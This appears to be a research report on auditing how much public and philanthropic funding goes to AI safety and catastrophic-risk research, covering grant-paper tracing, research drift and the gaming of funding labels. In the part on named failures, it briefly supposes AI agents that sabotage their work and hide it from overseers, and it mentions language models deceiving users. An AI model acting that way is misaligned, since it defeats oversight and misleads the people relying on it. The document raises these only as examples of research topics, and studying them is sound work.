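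*Enabling Discoveries* (2020) also describes the opposite problem: researchers occasionally credit a grant in a paper on a seemingly unrelated subject. Such a paper can't show by itself how much the grant contributed. The grant may have led to an unexpected idea, or it may have paid for a student's time while the main funding came from elsewhere, and some acknowledgements are little more than a courtesy.

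Many papers credit several awards, which raises the same counting problem as awards with several aims. For example, the NSF repository lists four award numbers for the conference paper *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Counting the paper in full under each award would count it four times, and splitting it equally would assume that all four awards contributed equally.

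The auditor also has to wait for the outputs. Qian and colleagues found that a grant's publications typically peak two to four years after it starts. About half of the NSF grants that began in 2011 had produced at least half of their 14-year total of papers within two years. The earliest papers are the least informative about a plan, because researchers may have done much of the work before the money arrived. In a study of NIH grants, described below, a few papers came out before the year their grant began.

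*Assessing the quality of studies funded by the Israel National Institute* found no peer-reviewed publication for 37% of 364 health policy projects. It cites one study in which 300 grants from spine medicine organizations led to 216 papers, and another in which 4,451 of NIH's main research grants led to 55,053 papers over 20 years, or about 12 each. An auditor who pools all the papers will therefore give much more weight to some kinds of grants than to others.

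Grants also produce more than papers. Qian and colleagues point out that papers capture less of what NSF funds than of what NIH funds, because NSF awards often produce software, datasets, instruments and training. In AI safety, a grant's most useful result might be a test for dangerous capabilities or a tool for examining language models. One such tool, the National Deep Inference Fabric, could support dozens of other teams' papers without appearing in their acknowledgements. An auditor should classify the software and datasets in project reports along with the papers.

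### What acknowledgements reveal about AI funders

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021), Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues at CSET and the company SciTech Strategies used acknowledgements to examine the AI portfolios of six large public funders, including NSF and NIH. They grouped 104.9 million papers into clusters based on which papers cite one another, and 600 of these clusters were mainly about AI. Because about 83% of the papers named no funder, they concluded that they couldn't compare funders directly, and instead compared each funder with itself. For NSF, for example, they calculated the share of papers in each AI cluster that credited it, and treated NSF as a contributor wherever that share was above its median of 1.7%.

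Comparing subjects is a sensible way to handle missing data. If researchers in every subject are equally likely to forget to credit NSF, the omissions mostly cancel out. They won't cancel out if safety researchers forget more often than others, or publish more of their work in places that the databases don't cover.

NSF was above its median for fast-growing clusters on interpretable machine learning, bias and fairness, and adversarial neural networks. This is weak evidence that NSF prefers trustworthy AI. By definition, every funder is above its own median in about half of the 600 clusters, and NSF was above it in 13 of the 20 fast-growing clusters that Rahkovsky and colleagues listed, including all five on robotics.

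The conference tracker's creators started from the papers instead. They searched the full texts of their safety papers for names from a list of safety organizations, programs and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve, 150 (16%) were affiliated with or supported by a tracked organization or funder. Across all years, the figure was about 600 of 2,300. Open Philanthropy was by far the most common philanthropic funder, credited in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

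These figures are lower bounds because the search covered only organizations on the list, affiliations on the first page, and the first part of the acknowledgements. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and they couldn't retrieve 45 papers from 2026. Correcting for the 10% raises the 2026 share from 16% to about 17%. Even if all 45 missing papers had a tracked backer, the share would be only 21%.

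From 2019 to 2025, by comparison, roughly a third of the retrieved papers had a tracked backer. The fall therefore looks real, unless the list leaves out many of the newer safety groups. The tracker's creators conclude that most of the growth in safety research is coming from outside the dedicated safety organizations. Universities or general science agencies may have funded the other 804 papers from 2026. Finding out how many NSF funded would require searching the acknowledgements again.

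### How often medical papers depart from their grants

The largest measurement of how far research departs from its plans is *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), in which Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues measured how often NIH grants in one area lead to papers in another. NIH's RCDC system assigns categories to grants but not to papers, so they trained software on the grants' abstracts and categories, then used it to categorize the papers. Their data cover 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016 and 715,961 papers. Many papers credit more than one grant, so there are about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

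They called a category "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant didn't. Some RCDC categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so they also repeated the analysis with similar categories combined into 32 groups.

| Result | Original categories | Similar categories combined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, after allowing for wrongly assigned categories | 66% | 55% |
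| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

The 70% includes papers that do what their grant promised and more, such as a paper from a diabetes grant that also covers heart disease. Only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant. Aslan and colleagues say their results support both sides of an old argument between people who want to direct money at particular diseases and people who think discoveries come from unexpected places.

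Their method performed fairly well in a small check. Two experts used a standard list of diseases to classify 38 grants and one paper from each, without knowing which abstracts belonged together. The software had found an unexpected disease category in 19 of the 38 pairs, and the experts' labels confirmed 18 of them. The experts' labels differed for four of the other 19 pairs.

The true rate of departure could still be lower than the table suggests. The software was trained on grant abstracts and may make more mistakes on papers. Papers with several grants may also inflate the rate. For example, a paper about cancer funded by a cancer grant and an aging grant may look like a departure from the aging grant even though the work went as planned. Aslan and colleagues also caution that a category they call unexpected may not have surprised the researchers, who might have planned the work without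 mentioning it in the abstract.

NIH sometimes sets funds aside for a narrowly defined area and invites applications. Papers from those grants were about three to four percentage points more likely to fall into an unexpected category than papers from comparable grants. The difference is small, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't assume a dedicated safety program will produce only safety papers.

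The 13% should not be applied directly to AI, where the categories and researchers' habits are different, but it can serve as an illustration. Suppose 1,000 AI awards lead to two papers each, and 50 of the awards are relevant to catastrophic risk. If 13 of the 100 papers from those awards fall outside the category, and 2% of the other 1,900 papers fall inside it, there will be 125 relevant papers, 87 from relevant awards and 38 from the rest. About 30% of the relevant papers would then come from awards that a reader of abstracts had judged irrelevant.

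However, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of irrelevant papers would also flag 38 papers here, even if no project had changed direction. Someone has to read the flagged papers before the auditor reports them as relevant.

### Tracing NSF's safety awards

To trace a grant's papers, an auditor may first need to find its award number and investigators. NSF's announcement of the first eleven awards under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program gives titles, institutions and short descriptions, but no award numbers or investigators. For some awards, other public records supply missing details. One award went to the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, for work on systems that learn in unknown environments without taking too many risks. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), a university news article, names Nikolai Matni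 and George Pappas as the Pennsylvania researchers who developed the proposal. An auditor can use those names to find the award number, then look for papers that cite it.

The next step is to write down what outputs the abstract leads one to expect. According to the abstract of *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, an award to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta University, the project studies autonomous systems that combine several learning components and aims to prevent accidents such as collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. A paper on proving that a self-driving car will stay in its lane would fit the plan. A paper that applied the same proof methods to software for reading medical scans would depart from it, but the catastrophic-risk share wouldn't change, because neither paper would count under the sample prompt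 given earlier. Auditors only need to worry about departures that move the work into a different category.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison award may come closer to crossing one. NSF said the researchers would design algorithms to detect data unlike what a model normally sees. The investigators presented the project at a workshop in February 2025. Their slides, *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), begin with an example of that problem, in which a vision model trained on driving scenes labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95% confidence and treats the road as safe. They then turn to language models that answer questions about images.

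The concern about AI systems facing unfamiliar inputs appears in both the plan and the slides, but language models are a different kind of system from the one in the driving example. An auditor using a rule like Silva and Oduro's for adversarial robustness, which treats narrow vision models and language models differently, could therefore move this award into the safety category even though its basic question hasn't changed. It still wouldn't count as catastrophic-risk research unless the team studied a dangerous behavior or capability. Slides are also weaker evidence than papers, because researchers choose examples to suit their audience, and this audience had come to discuss AI safety.

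The program's researchers as a group were also becoming interested in language models. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on the same workshop, most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical ways of checking that systems behave correctly) or the study of computer-controlled machinery. The organizers invited specialists in language and machine-learning theory to broaden the discussion. The resulting agenda includes attacks on AI agents and reasoning models, and the safety of robots and medical systems. Its summary of representative research problems doesn't mention weapons or loss of human control, so a shift toward language models doesn't necessarily make the research more relevant to catastrophic risk.

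Automatic linking can go wrong when a paper doesn't give its award number. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) credits only "the NSF Safe Learning Enabled Systems project" in its acknowledgements. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. That topic fits the program well, but it isn't enough to identify the award, because three of the eleven awards have reinforcement learning in their titles and NSF ran a second round of the program in 2024.

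The acknowledgements include five NSF award numbers, but those awards pay for a national computing service that the researchers used. Software that matches award numbers would therefore credit the computing service and miss the safety program. Dalsgaard and colleagues used the same service for their study of funding databases, and their paper lists the same five numbers. The software would record that study and the paper on safe reinforcement learning as outputs of the same awards.

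Splitting the credit among grants wouldn't help much. The reinforcement learning paper cites six numbered grants, one of them from the US Army, so an equal split would give five-sixths of the credit to computing infrastructure. The acknowledgements also name the Navy and the defense research agency DARPA, but not Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the NSF program. A count of papers that credit Open Philanthropy would therefore miss this one, which is another reason to treat the tracker's 120 as a minimum.

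It is too early to judge the first eleven awards by their papers. NSF made the awards in 2023, so if they follow the usual pattern, their output will peak between 2025 and 2027.

### Telling drift from discovery

Suppose researchers receive a grant to measure when language models deceive their users. They find that many apparent lies are really mistakes about what the model knows, and they publish three papers on that instead. This is ordinary discovery, because the new question came out of the old one and the answer will help anyone who studies deception. If they instead publish three papers on making language models run faster, none of which measures deception, the project has drifted. Both sets of papers depart from the grant's abstract, and software that only compares categories might treat them alike.

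The auditor should look at all of an award's outputs before deciding, because a single paper on another subject means little if four others carry out the plan. Papers from the first year and papers that credit many grants deserve less weight. If the final report doesn't explain a departure from the plan, the auditor can ask the investigators, although they have an obvious incentive to say that a discovery led to the change.

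To judge a whole program, the auditor needs to compare it with others. If 20 of a safety program's 60 papers fall outside the safety category, that may be normal for AI research, or it may be a sign that applicants promised safety work they didn't intend to do. The auditor could take other AI programs of the same age, label each award's planned topic, and count how many of its papers fall outside that topic. If the usual share is also about a third, the safety program is unremarkable. If it is a tenth, the expected number is only about six of the 60 papers, and the funder has reason to investigate. The auditor should also count how many awards the 20 papers came from, since one large award might account for most of them.

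If research is simply unpredictable, some projects should move into safety while others move out. A funder should be more concerned if safety awards regularly turn into work on making AI more capable, and too few projects move the other way to make up for them. The funder would then have paid for less safety research than the grant abstracts suggested, though the papers can't show whether the researchers misled it or just followed the results, the available data or their students' interests.

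## How are funding categories gamed, and which definitions resist it?

Gaming means changing how work is worded or reported, but not the work itself, to get it into a favored category. Applicants can add words that a funder likes, agencies can relabel programs they already run, and auditors can choose the definition that gives the answer they want. Most of the evidence comes from climate spending and medical research, not AI. Honest mistakes can look like gaming in the data, so useful rules have to guard against both.

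### Applicants who change their wording

The best evidence comes from words that disappeared from grant abstracts. Researchers at Harvard Medical School measured how often words such as "gender" and "ethnicity" appeared in the abstracts of 17,701 grants that NIH awarded in 2024 and 2025. The rate fell 25% between January 2024 and June 2025, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*. NIH might have funded different projects, so the researchers also compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants that appeared in both years. Diversity-related words disappeared from those abstracts at ten times the rate of other words, Medthority (2025) reported.

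Some projects may have changed along with their abstracts, and some researchers said NIH officials had told them to remove the words. Still, the comparison is good evidence that an abstract's wording can change sharply while the grant continues. An auditor who measured research on ethnic minorities by counting those words would probably have overstated any real decline.

Applicants can also swap one term for another. Grist counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a fall of 83% (Grist's article gives 77%). NSF approved fewer climate grants, which explains part of the fall, but mentions of "extreme weather" rose.

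Some applicants also exaggerate the future impact of their research. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 senior academics at two universities in the UK and Australia about the impact statements researchers wrote in funding proposals. They found that embellishment was normal, Times Higher Education reported. Some interviewees called the predictions "made up stories", according to The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*. Interviews at two universities can't show how common this is nationally. The UK's main research funder announced in 2020 that it was suspending the requirement to include these statements, according to LSE's *Works of fiction* (2020).

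There is less evidence about gaming in AI safety funding. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) suggests that researchers may describe ordinary work on AI capabilities as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

Language models have made rewording easier. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 funded abstracts for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these terms rose 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, while sentence and abstract length hardly changed.

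Tidying up an abstract with a language model isn't gaming, because it doesn't misdescribe the project. Counts of telltale words are also an unstable measure of who uses language models. They have recently fallen at NSF and the UK funder, and Naser can't tell whether researchers use the models less, newer models write differently, or people have learned to avoid those words.

More importantly for auditors, Qian and colleagues found that when the same investigator relied more heavily on a language model, the abstract tended to be closer to what the agency had recently funded. Going from low to high use lowered an award's distinctiveness by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. High use was also associated with a four-point higher chance of funding at NIH, but there was no clear association at NSF.

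Qian and colleagues tested whether this was only a matter of style by having a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing their content. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals, so the projects themselves seem to have become more alike. If a funder starts a large safety program, language models might therefore shift later proposals toward its subjects even if no applicant is trying to game the category.

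### Agencies that relabel their spending

Since 1998, wealthy countries have used a label called a Rio marker to report which of their foreign aid projects help limit climate change. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked the labels of 21 donor countries using keyword searches and then reading project descriptions. Donors had marked 10,414 of 636,962 projects. At least 3,226 of the marked projects, or 31%, clearly had nothing to do with climate. The marked projects included a Belgian film festival, tobacco control, and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

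Michaelowa and Michaelowa tested whether politics affected the labels by comparing them with conditions in each donor country. Donors marked about 0.1 percentage points more of their projects for each additional percentage point of parliamentary seats held by green parties, after accounting for what the projects did. The effect is modest, though donors marked only 1.6% of all projects. The study's models explained at most about 15% of the variation.

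Confusion and haste probably explain many of the errors. The marker covered only projects that reduce greenhouse gases, but many officials also applied it to projects that help people adapt to a changing climate. Donors also left 12,238 climate-related projects unmarked. Most of these concerned adaptation, but they included more than half of the projects that reduce greenhouse gases, which is hard to explain if donors only wanted to inflate their totals.

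The European Union had a stronger incentive, because it had promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. The European Commission reported spending €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that this was at least €72 billion too high and the true share was about 13%.

The Commission had counted 0%, 40% or 100% of each type of spending as climate action. For one large group of farm payments, it counted a fifth of the budget at 40%. This added 8% of the payments, or €17.5 billion, to the climate total, although the auditors judged the payments' contribution to climate action negligible. Similarly, if NSF counted 8% of its roughly $800 million in AI funding as safety research, it would report $64 million, more than three times the $20 million in programs devoted to trustworthy AI, without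 funding any new projects.

The Commission also changed some labels afterward by applying the next budget's rules to transport and energy projects from 2014–2020. This raised the climate contribution of the fund that paid for them from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the change, the reported total would have been about 19% of the budget, just short of the target.

The auditors also examined 24 projects from Horizon 2020, the EU's research program, and judged the climate percentage unreasonable for nine. Ten air transport projects received different percentages despite similar descriptions and aims. The errors in the nine projects came to only about €0.3 billion, or 1% of the program's reported climate spending.

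The European Court of Auditors documented generous and inconsistent assumptions, but these don't prove that officials set out to reach the target dishonestly. The court called its own estimates indicative. The climate cases show that a spending target gives agencies a reason to relabel their programs, but not that any AI funder has done so.

Labels can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. Open Philanthropy classed its $5 million grant to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program under potential risks from advanced AI. An auditor who relied on that label would count the full $5 million as catastrophic-risk research, although most of the first eleven projects NSF chose concerned vehicles, robots and other autonomous machinery.

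### Auditors who choose the definition

The aid data can support three very different headlines:

| Definition of a wrongly marked project | Share of marked projects |
|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to climate | 31% |
| Not clearly related to climate, including projects with vague descriptions | 59% |
| Not shown to reduce greenhouse gases, the marker's official purpose | 73% |

A donor defending its record could cite the first figure and a critic could cite the third, though both figures come from the same projects and labels. Michaelowa and Michaelowa gave all three figures and used the most lenient definition for much of their analysis.

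AI auditors have just as much discretion, since where they draw the category's boundary and which model and prompt they use can each change the result by a factor of several. This would make gaming easy, though it isn't evidence that auditors have done it. They can protect their results by fixing the definitions in advance and reporting a share for each nested category.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

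A project can meet a definition of safety research even if ordinary AI progress would have achieved most of the same results. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in AI capability as advances in safety. A common method is to report a higher score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of properties such as truthfulness or resistance to attack.

Ren and colleagues collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general capability. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. That score captured about 71% of the variation among the models. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated:

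capability correlation = rank correlation across models (capability score, safety score)

A correlation of 1 means that the more capable of any two models always scores as safer on that benchmark, and −1 means it always scores as less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Handling deliberately tricky sentences | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
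| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 0.68. A developer could therefore raise its scores on several safety benchmarks by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without doing any safety research.

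If the correlation is high, later models will probably improve on the property without a safety grant, so the grant may add little. The property can still be important, as truthfulness is even if more capable models are more truthful. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. BBQ-accuracy, which is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

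Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the way a benchmark is scored can determine whether it seems to measure capability. They studied R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. But the share of safe records that models correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16.

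A program that called every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.69, better than five of the 21 real models. If *b* is the share of records that are unsafe, the score for always answering "unsafe" is:

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so a classifier that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Grant audits can have the same problem. If half of the awards in a test set are relevant to catastrophic risk, a classifier that marks every award as relevant gets an F1 of 0.67. Reporting precision and recall separately would reveal that the classifier marks everything as relevant.

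Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models. An auditor should therefore be wary of a proposal whose only evidence of safety is a higher benchmark score, but shouldn't automatically exclude a project because of a correlation with capability.

### NSF's rule against incidental safety gains

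NSF tried to keep such work out of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Its 2023 call for proposals excluded projects that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. A project to make an image classifier more accurate wouldn't qualify just because the improved classifier might cause fewer accidents.

Applicants also had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, identify the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check this. NSF said it would return any proposal that lacked separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and validation. Projects over $800,000 had to include an experiment on a real system that uses machine learning.

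These requirements make it harder for an applicant to qualify just by adding a sentence about safe AI. The word "primarily" leaves room for argument, though, because an applicant could add a small safety experiment and call it the main purpose. The requirements also don't exclude safety research that happens to help developers build more capable systems.

An auditor of catastrophic-risk research shouldn't copy all of NSF's rules. NSF's call excluded research on securing AI against adversaries, and an audit with the same exclusion would leave out some work on keeping people from misusing dangerous models.

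### Rules that make gaming harder

The following rules address different kinds of gaming. Several are already in use, but that doesn't show that they prevent it.

| Rule | Gaming it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the research plan without the benefit statement | Applicants' wording | Proposed; benefit statements caused most errors in the Cruz search |
| Require a named failure and a path from the method to reducing it | Applicants' wording | NSF used a similar rule; its effect on gaming is unknown |
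| Exclude safety gains that only follow from better performance | Applicants' wording and agencies' relabeling | NSF and ETO use versions of it; its effect on gaming is unknown |
| Make each award's split add up to 100% | Agencies' relabeling | UK health funders use it; it prevents double counting but not exaggeration |
| Keep coders independent of the funder | Agencies' relabeling | Independent checks found large overstatements in climate spending |
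| Recheck labels against outputs | Applicants' wording and agencies' relabeling | Researchers have tested it for changes of subject in medicine, not for gaming |
| Fix the definitions in advance and report several | Auditors' choice of definition | Proposed; studies have measured the problem but not how well this solves it |

Removing the benefit statement would stop the simplest trick, which is adding a final sentence about making AI safe, but an applicant could then put the same words in the research plan. The next rule is more important because it requires applicants to name something the project will do.

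A named failure is a specific way that an AI system, or someone using it, could cause very large-scale harm. Suppose an abstract describes a project on AI agents that sabotage their work and hide the sabotage from the people overseeing them. The researchers will train a monitor on examples of hidden sabotage, then measure how many more cases it catches than existing monitors do. This abstract gives a failure, a method and a way to tell whether the method reduces the failure, while an abstract that says only "We will make AI agents more trustworthy" gives none of them.

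Applicants can also invent paths to impact. Many of the statements that Chubb and Watermeyer's interviewees disparaged were "pathways to impact", and LSE points out that a grant application can only predict impact. The auditor should therefore count only steps that the researchers will carry out during the project, ending in a measurement. Whether companies later adopt the monitor is too uncertain to affect the label.

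Under the rule that excludes incidental gains, a project isn't safety research if its only planned measurements are speed and accuracy, whatever the applicants promise in the abstract. ETO treats articles as less likely to count as safety research if they rely on benchmark gains to show their value.

Dollar splits work best when the categories must add up to the award's total. Suppose an award is split 60% to efficiency, 30% to safety and 10% to training. If the agency raises safety to 50%, it has to take 20 percentage points from the other two, and someone tracking those categories may object. Under full counting, it could raise safety to 100% without lowering the others. France's 2020 green budget classified spending as favorable (6.6%), mixed (0.9%), neutral (90.8%) or unfavorable (1.7%) for the environment. An AI audit could likewise have a category for research that may increase catastrophic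 risk, so that a funder's safety total doesn't hide it.

If an agency changes its percentages for past years, it should publish the old and new series together. Readers could then see that a rise like the one from €11 billion to €21 billion came from a new rule.

Independent coders could accept documents and factual corrections from the funder but would have the final say on each label. They might have their own reasons to prefer a high or low number, so they would still need a fixed definition. Choosing coders who disagree about how dangerous AI is would help reveal labels that depend on their beliefs.

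Checking outputs reveals when researchers didn't do the work they promised, but only years later. The European auditors found that the Commission had no system for monitoring the results of its climate spending, so it couldn't have corrected labels that turned out to be wrong. An AI funder could read the papers from a random sample of its safety awards each year and publish how many of those awards still belonged in the category.

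### The reworded-abstract test

An auditor can measure how easily wording changes a label by writing two abstracts for the same project. This one is invented:

> **Plain version**
>
> Large language models cost a lot to run. This project will develop ways to remove the parts of a trained model that contribute least to its answers. The team will shrink three open models by up to half and measure their speed, memory use and accuracy on standard tests of reading and mathematics. It will release the software and train two graduate students.

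> **Safety version:** Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm if people cannot control it. To make AI safer and better aligned with human values, this project will develop robust ways to remove the parts of a trained model that contribute least to its answers. The team will shrink three open models by up to half and use standard tests of reading and mathematics to measure their speed, memory use and accuracy, which trustworthy AI requires. It will release the software to the AI safety community and train two graduate students in responsible AI.

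The researchers will do the same work in both versions. Neither version measures a dangerous behavior, so the sample prompt given earlier should label both NONE. If the second version gets MAIN or PART, the label changed because the wording did.

One pair isn't enough to measure a flip rate. A full test could go as follows:

1. The auditor chooses 200 awards that experts agree are irrelevant to catastrophic risk and 60 that they agree are relevant.
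2. A writer adds safety vocabulary to the irrelevant abstracts and removes it from the relevant ones. The relevant abstracts still describe the behavior under study, but no longer use terms such as "AI safety" or "catastrophic risk".
3. The writer also makes a neutral paraphrase of every abstract, leaving the safety vocabulary as it was.
4. A specialist who hasn't seen the labels compares the versions and discards any set in which the aims, methods or measurements differ.
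5. Coders label all the versions in random order, and nobody sees two versions of the same award. If the coder is a language model, it labels each version in a separate session.
6. The auditor counts how often each new version gets a different label from the original.

The neutral paraphrases are necessary because labels can flip for other reasons. Two people may disagree about the same text, and a language model may answer differently the second time. Here are some invented results:

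| Awards | Flips after neutral paraphrase | Flips after changing safety vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 200 irrelevant awards, newly labeled relevant | 4 (2%) | 30 (15%) |
| 60 relevant awards, no longer labeled relevant | 3 (5%) | 12 (20%) |

Adding safety vocabulary raised the rate of label flips by about 13 percentage points. Suppose a portfolio has 1,000 awards, of which 50 are relevant, and a fifth of the other 950 applicants add safety vocabulary to their abstracts. The audit would label about 25 more awards as relevant, raising the reported share from 5% to about 7.5% with no change in the research. If researchers on the 50 relevant projects instead hid their safety vocabulary, as many NIH researchers seem to have done with diversity terms, the audit would lose about eight of those projects.

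A coder who labels every award NONE will have a flip rate of zero, because rewording an abstract never changes the label, but will miss every relevant award. Similarly, a program that always answers "unsafe" does well on R-Judge. The auditor therefore has to report recall on the original abstracts along with the flip rate.

The auditor can also use the same abstracts to test the rules. Coders would read them once in full and once without the benefit statements. A lower flip rate the second time would show that removing the statements helps. In the invented safety version, "robust ways" and "which trustworthy AI requires" would remain, because they are part of the research plan. For a harder test, the auditor could give experienced grant writers the codebook and ask them to get an irrelevant project into the category without changing its plan.

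The test is only a proposal. Qian and colleagues set a precedent for the neutral paraphrase by rewriting 2021 abstracts, but they measured how distinctive the abstracts were, not whether labels changed. The test also can't catch an applicant who adds a small, real safety experiment to an unrelated project. Splitting the award by budget share would limit that tactic, since an experiment that uses 2% of the budget would count for only 2% of the award.

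### Objections to strict and published rules

Strict rules may exclude early research that later turns out to be important. For example, someone has to define deception and work out how it might arise before anyone can measure it in language models, but that work may not include a method for reducing risk. ETO's rules make articles less likely to count if their main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for future research. Even Ren and colleagues, who strongly criticize abstract arguments about AI safety, say that speculation can help identify ways AI could fail.

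An auditor can reduce this problem by giving foundational work its own tag. A tagged project would still have to name a failure, but it wouldn't need a finished path to reducing it. The auditor would report the tagged awards separately so that readers could add them to the total. If applicants began using the tag for work with little connection to the failure they named, readers would at least see the category grow. The strict rule does more damage when a funder uses it to choose awards than when an auditor uses it to count them, because the excluded research might never happen.

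Applicants can learn published rules and write proposals to satisfy them. Ren and colleagues describe how early researchers on one kind of robustness proposed measures that controlled for general capability, but later work drifted back to measures that didn't. Rules about vocabulary are the easiest to satisfy, since adding a sentence takes little effort. Rules about planned measurements are harder to game, and outsiders can later check whether the measurements took place. An applicant who learns the rule and adds a serious test of a dangerous capability isn't gaming it, because the project has become more relevant.

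NIH's experience suggests secret rules don't work well, even though they would be harder to learn in principle. The agency uses a text analysis tool to flag grants that contain certain words. Government Executive (2026) reports that employees haven't received the list, so some compiled their own from terms that had caused trouble, including "gender", "racism" and "climate change". People who have to guess at the rules may avoid more words than necessary, and outsiders can't check whether the tool is accurate or fair.

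A better approach is to publish the codebook but withhold the list of awards the auditor will reread and the list of abstracts in the rewording test until the audit is finished. Applicants and agencies would know what counts but couldn't prepare only the awards that would be checked. The auditor would then release both lists with the labels.
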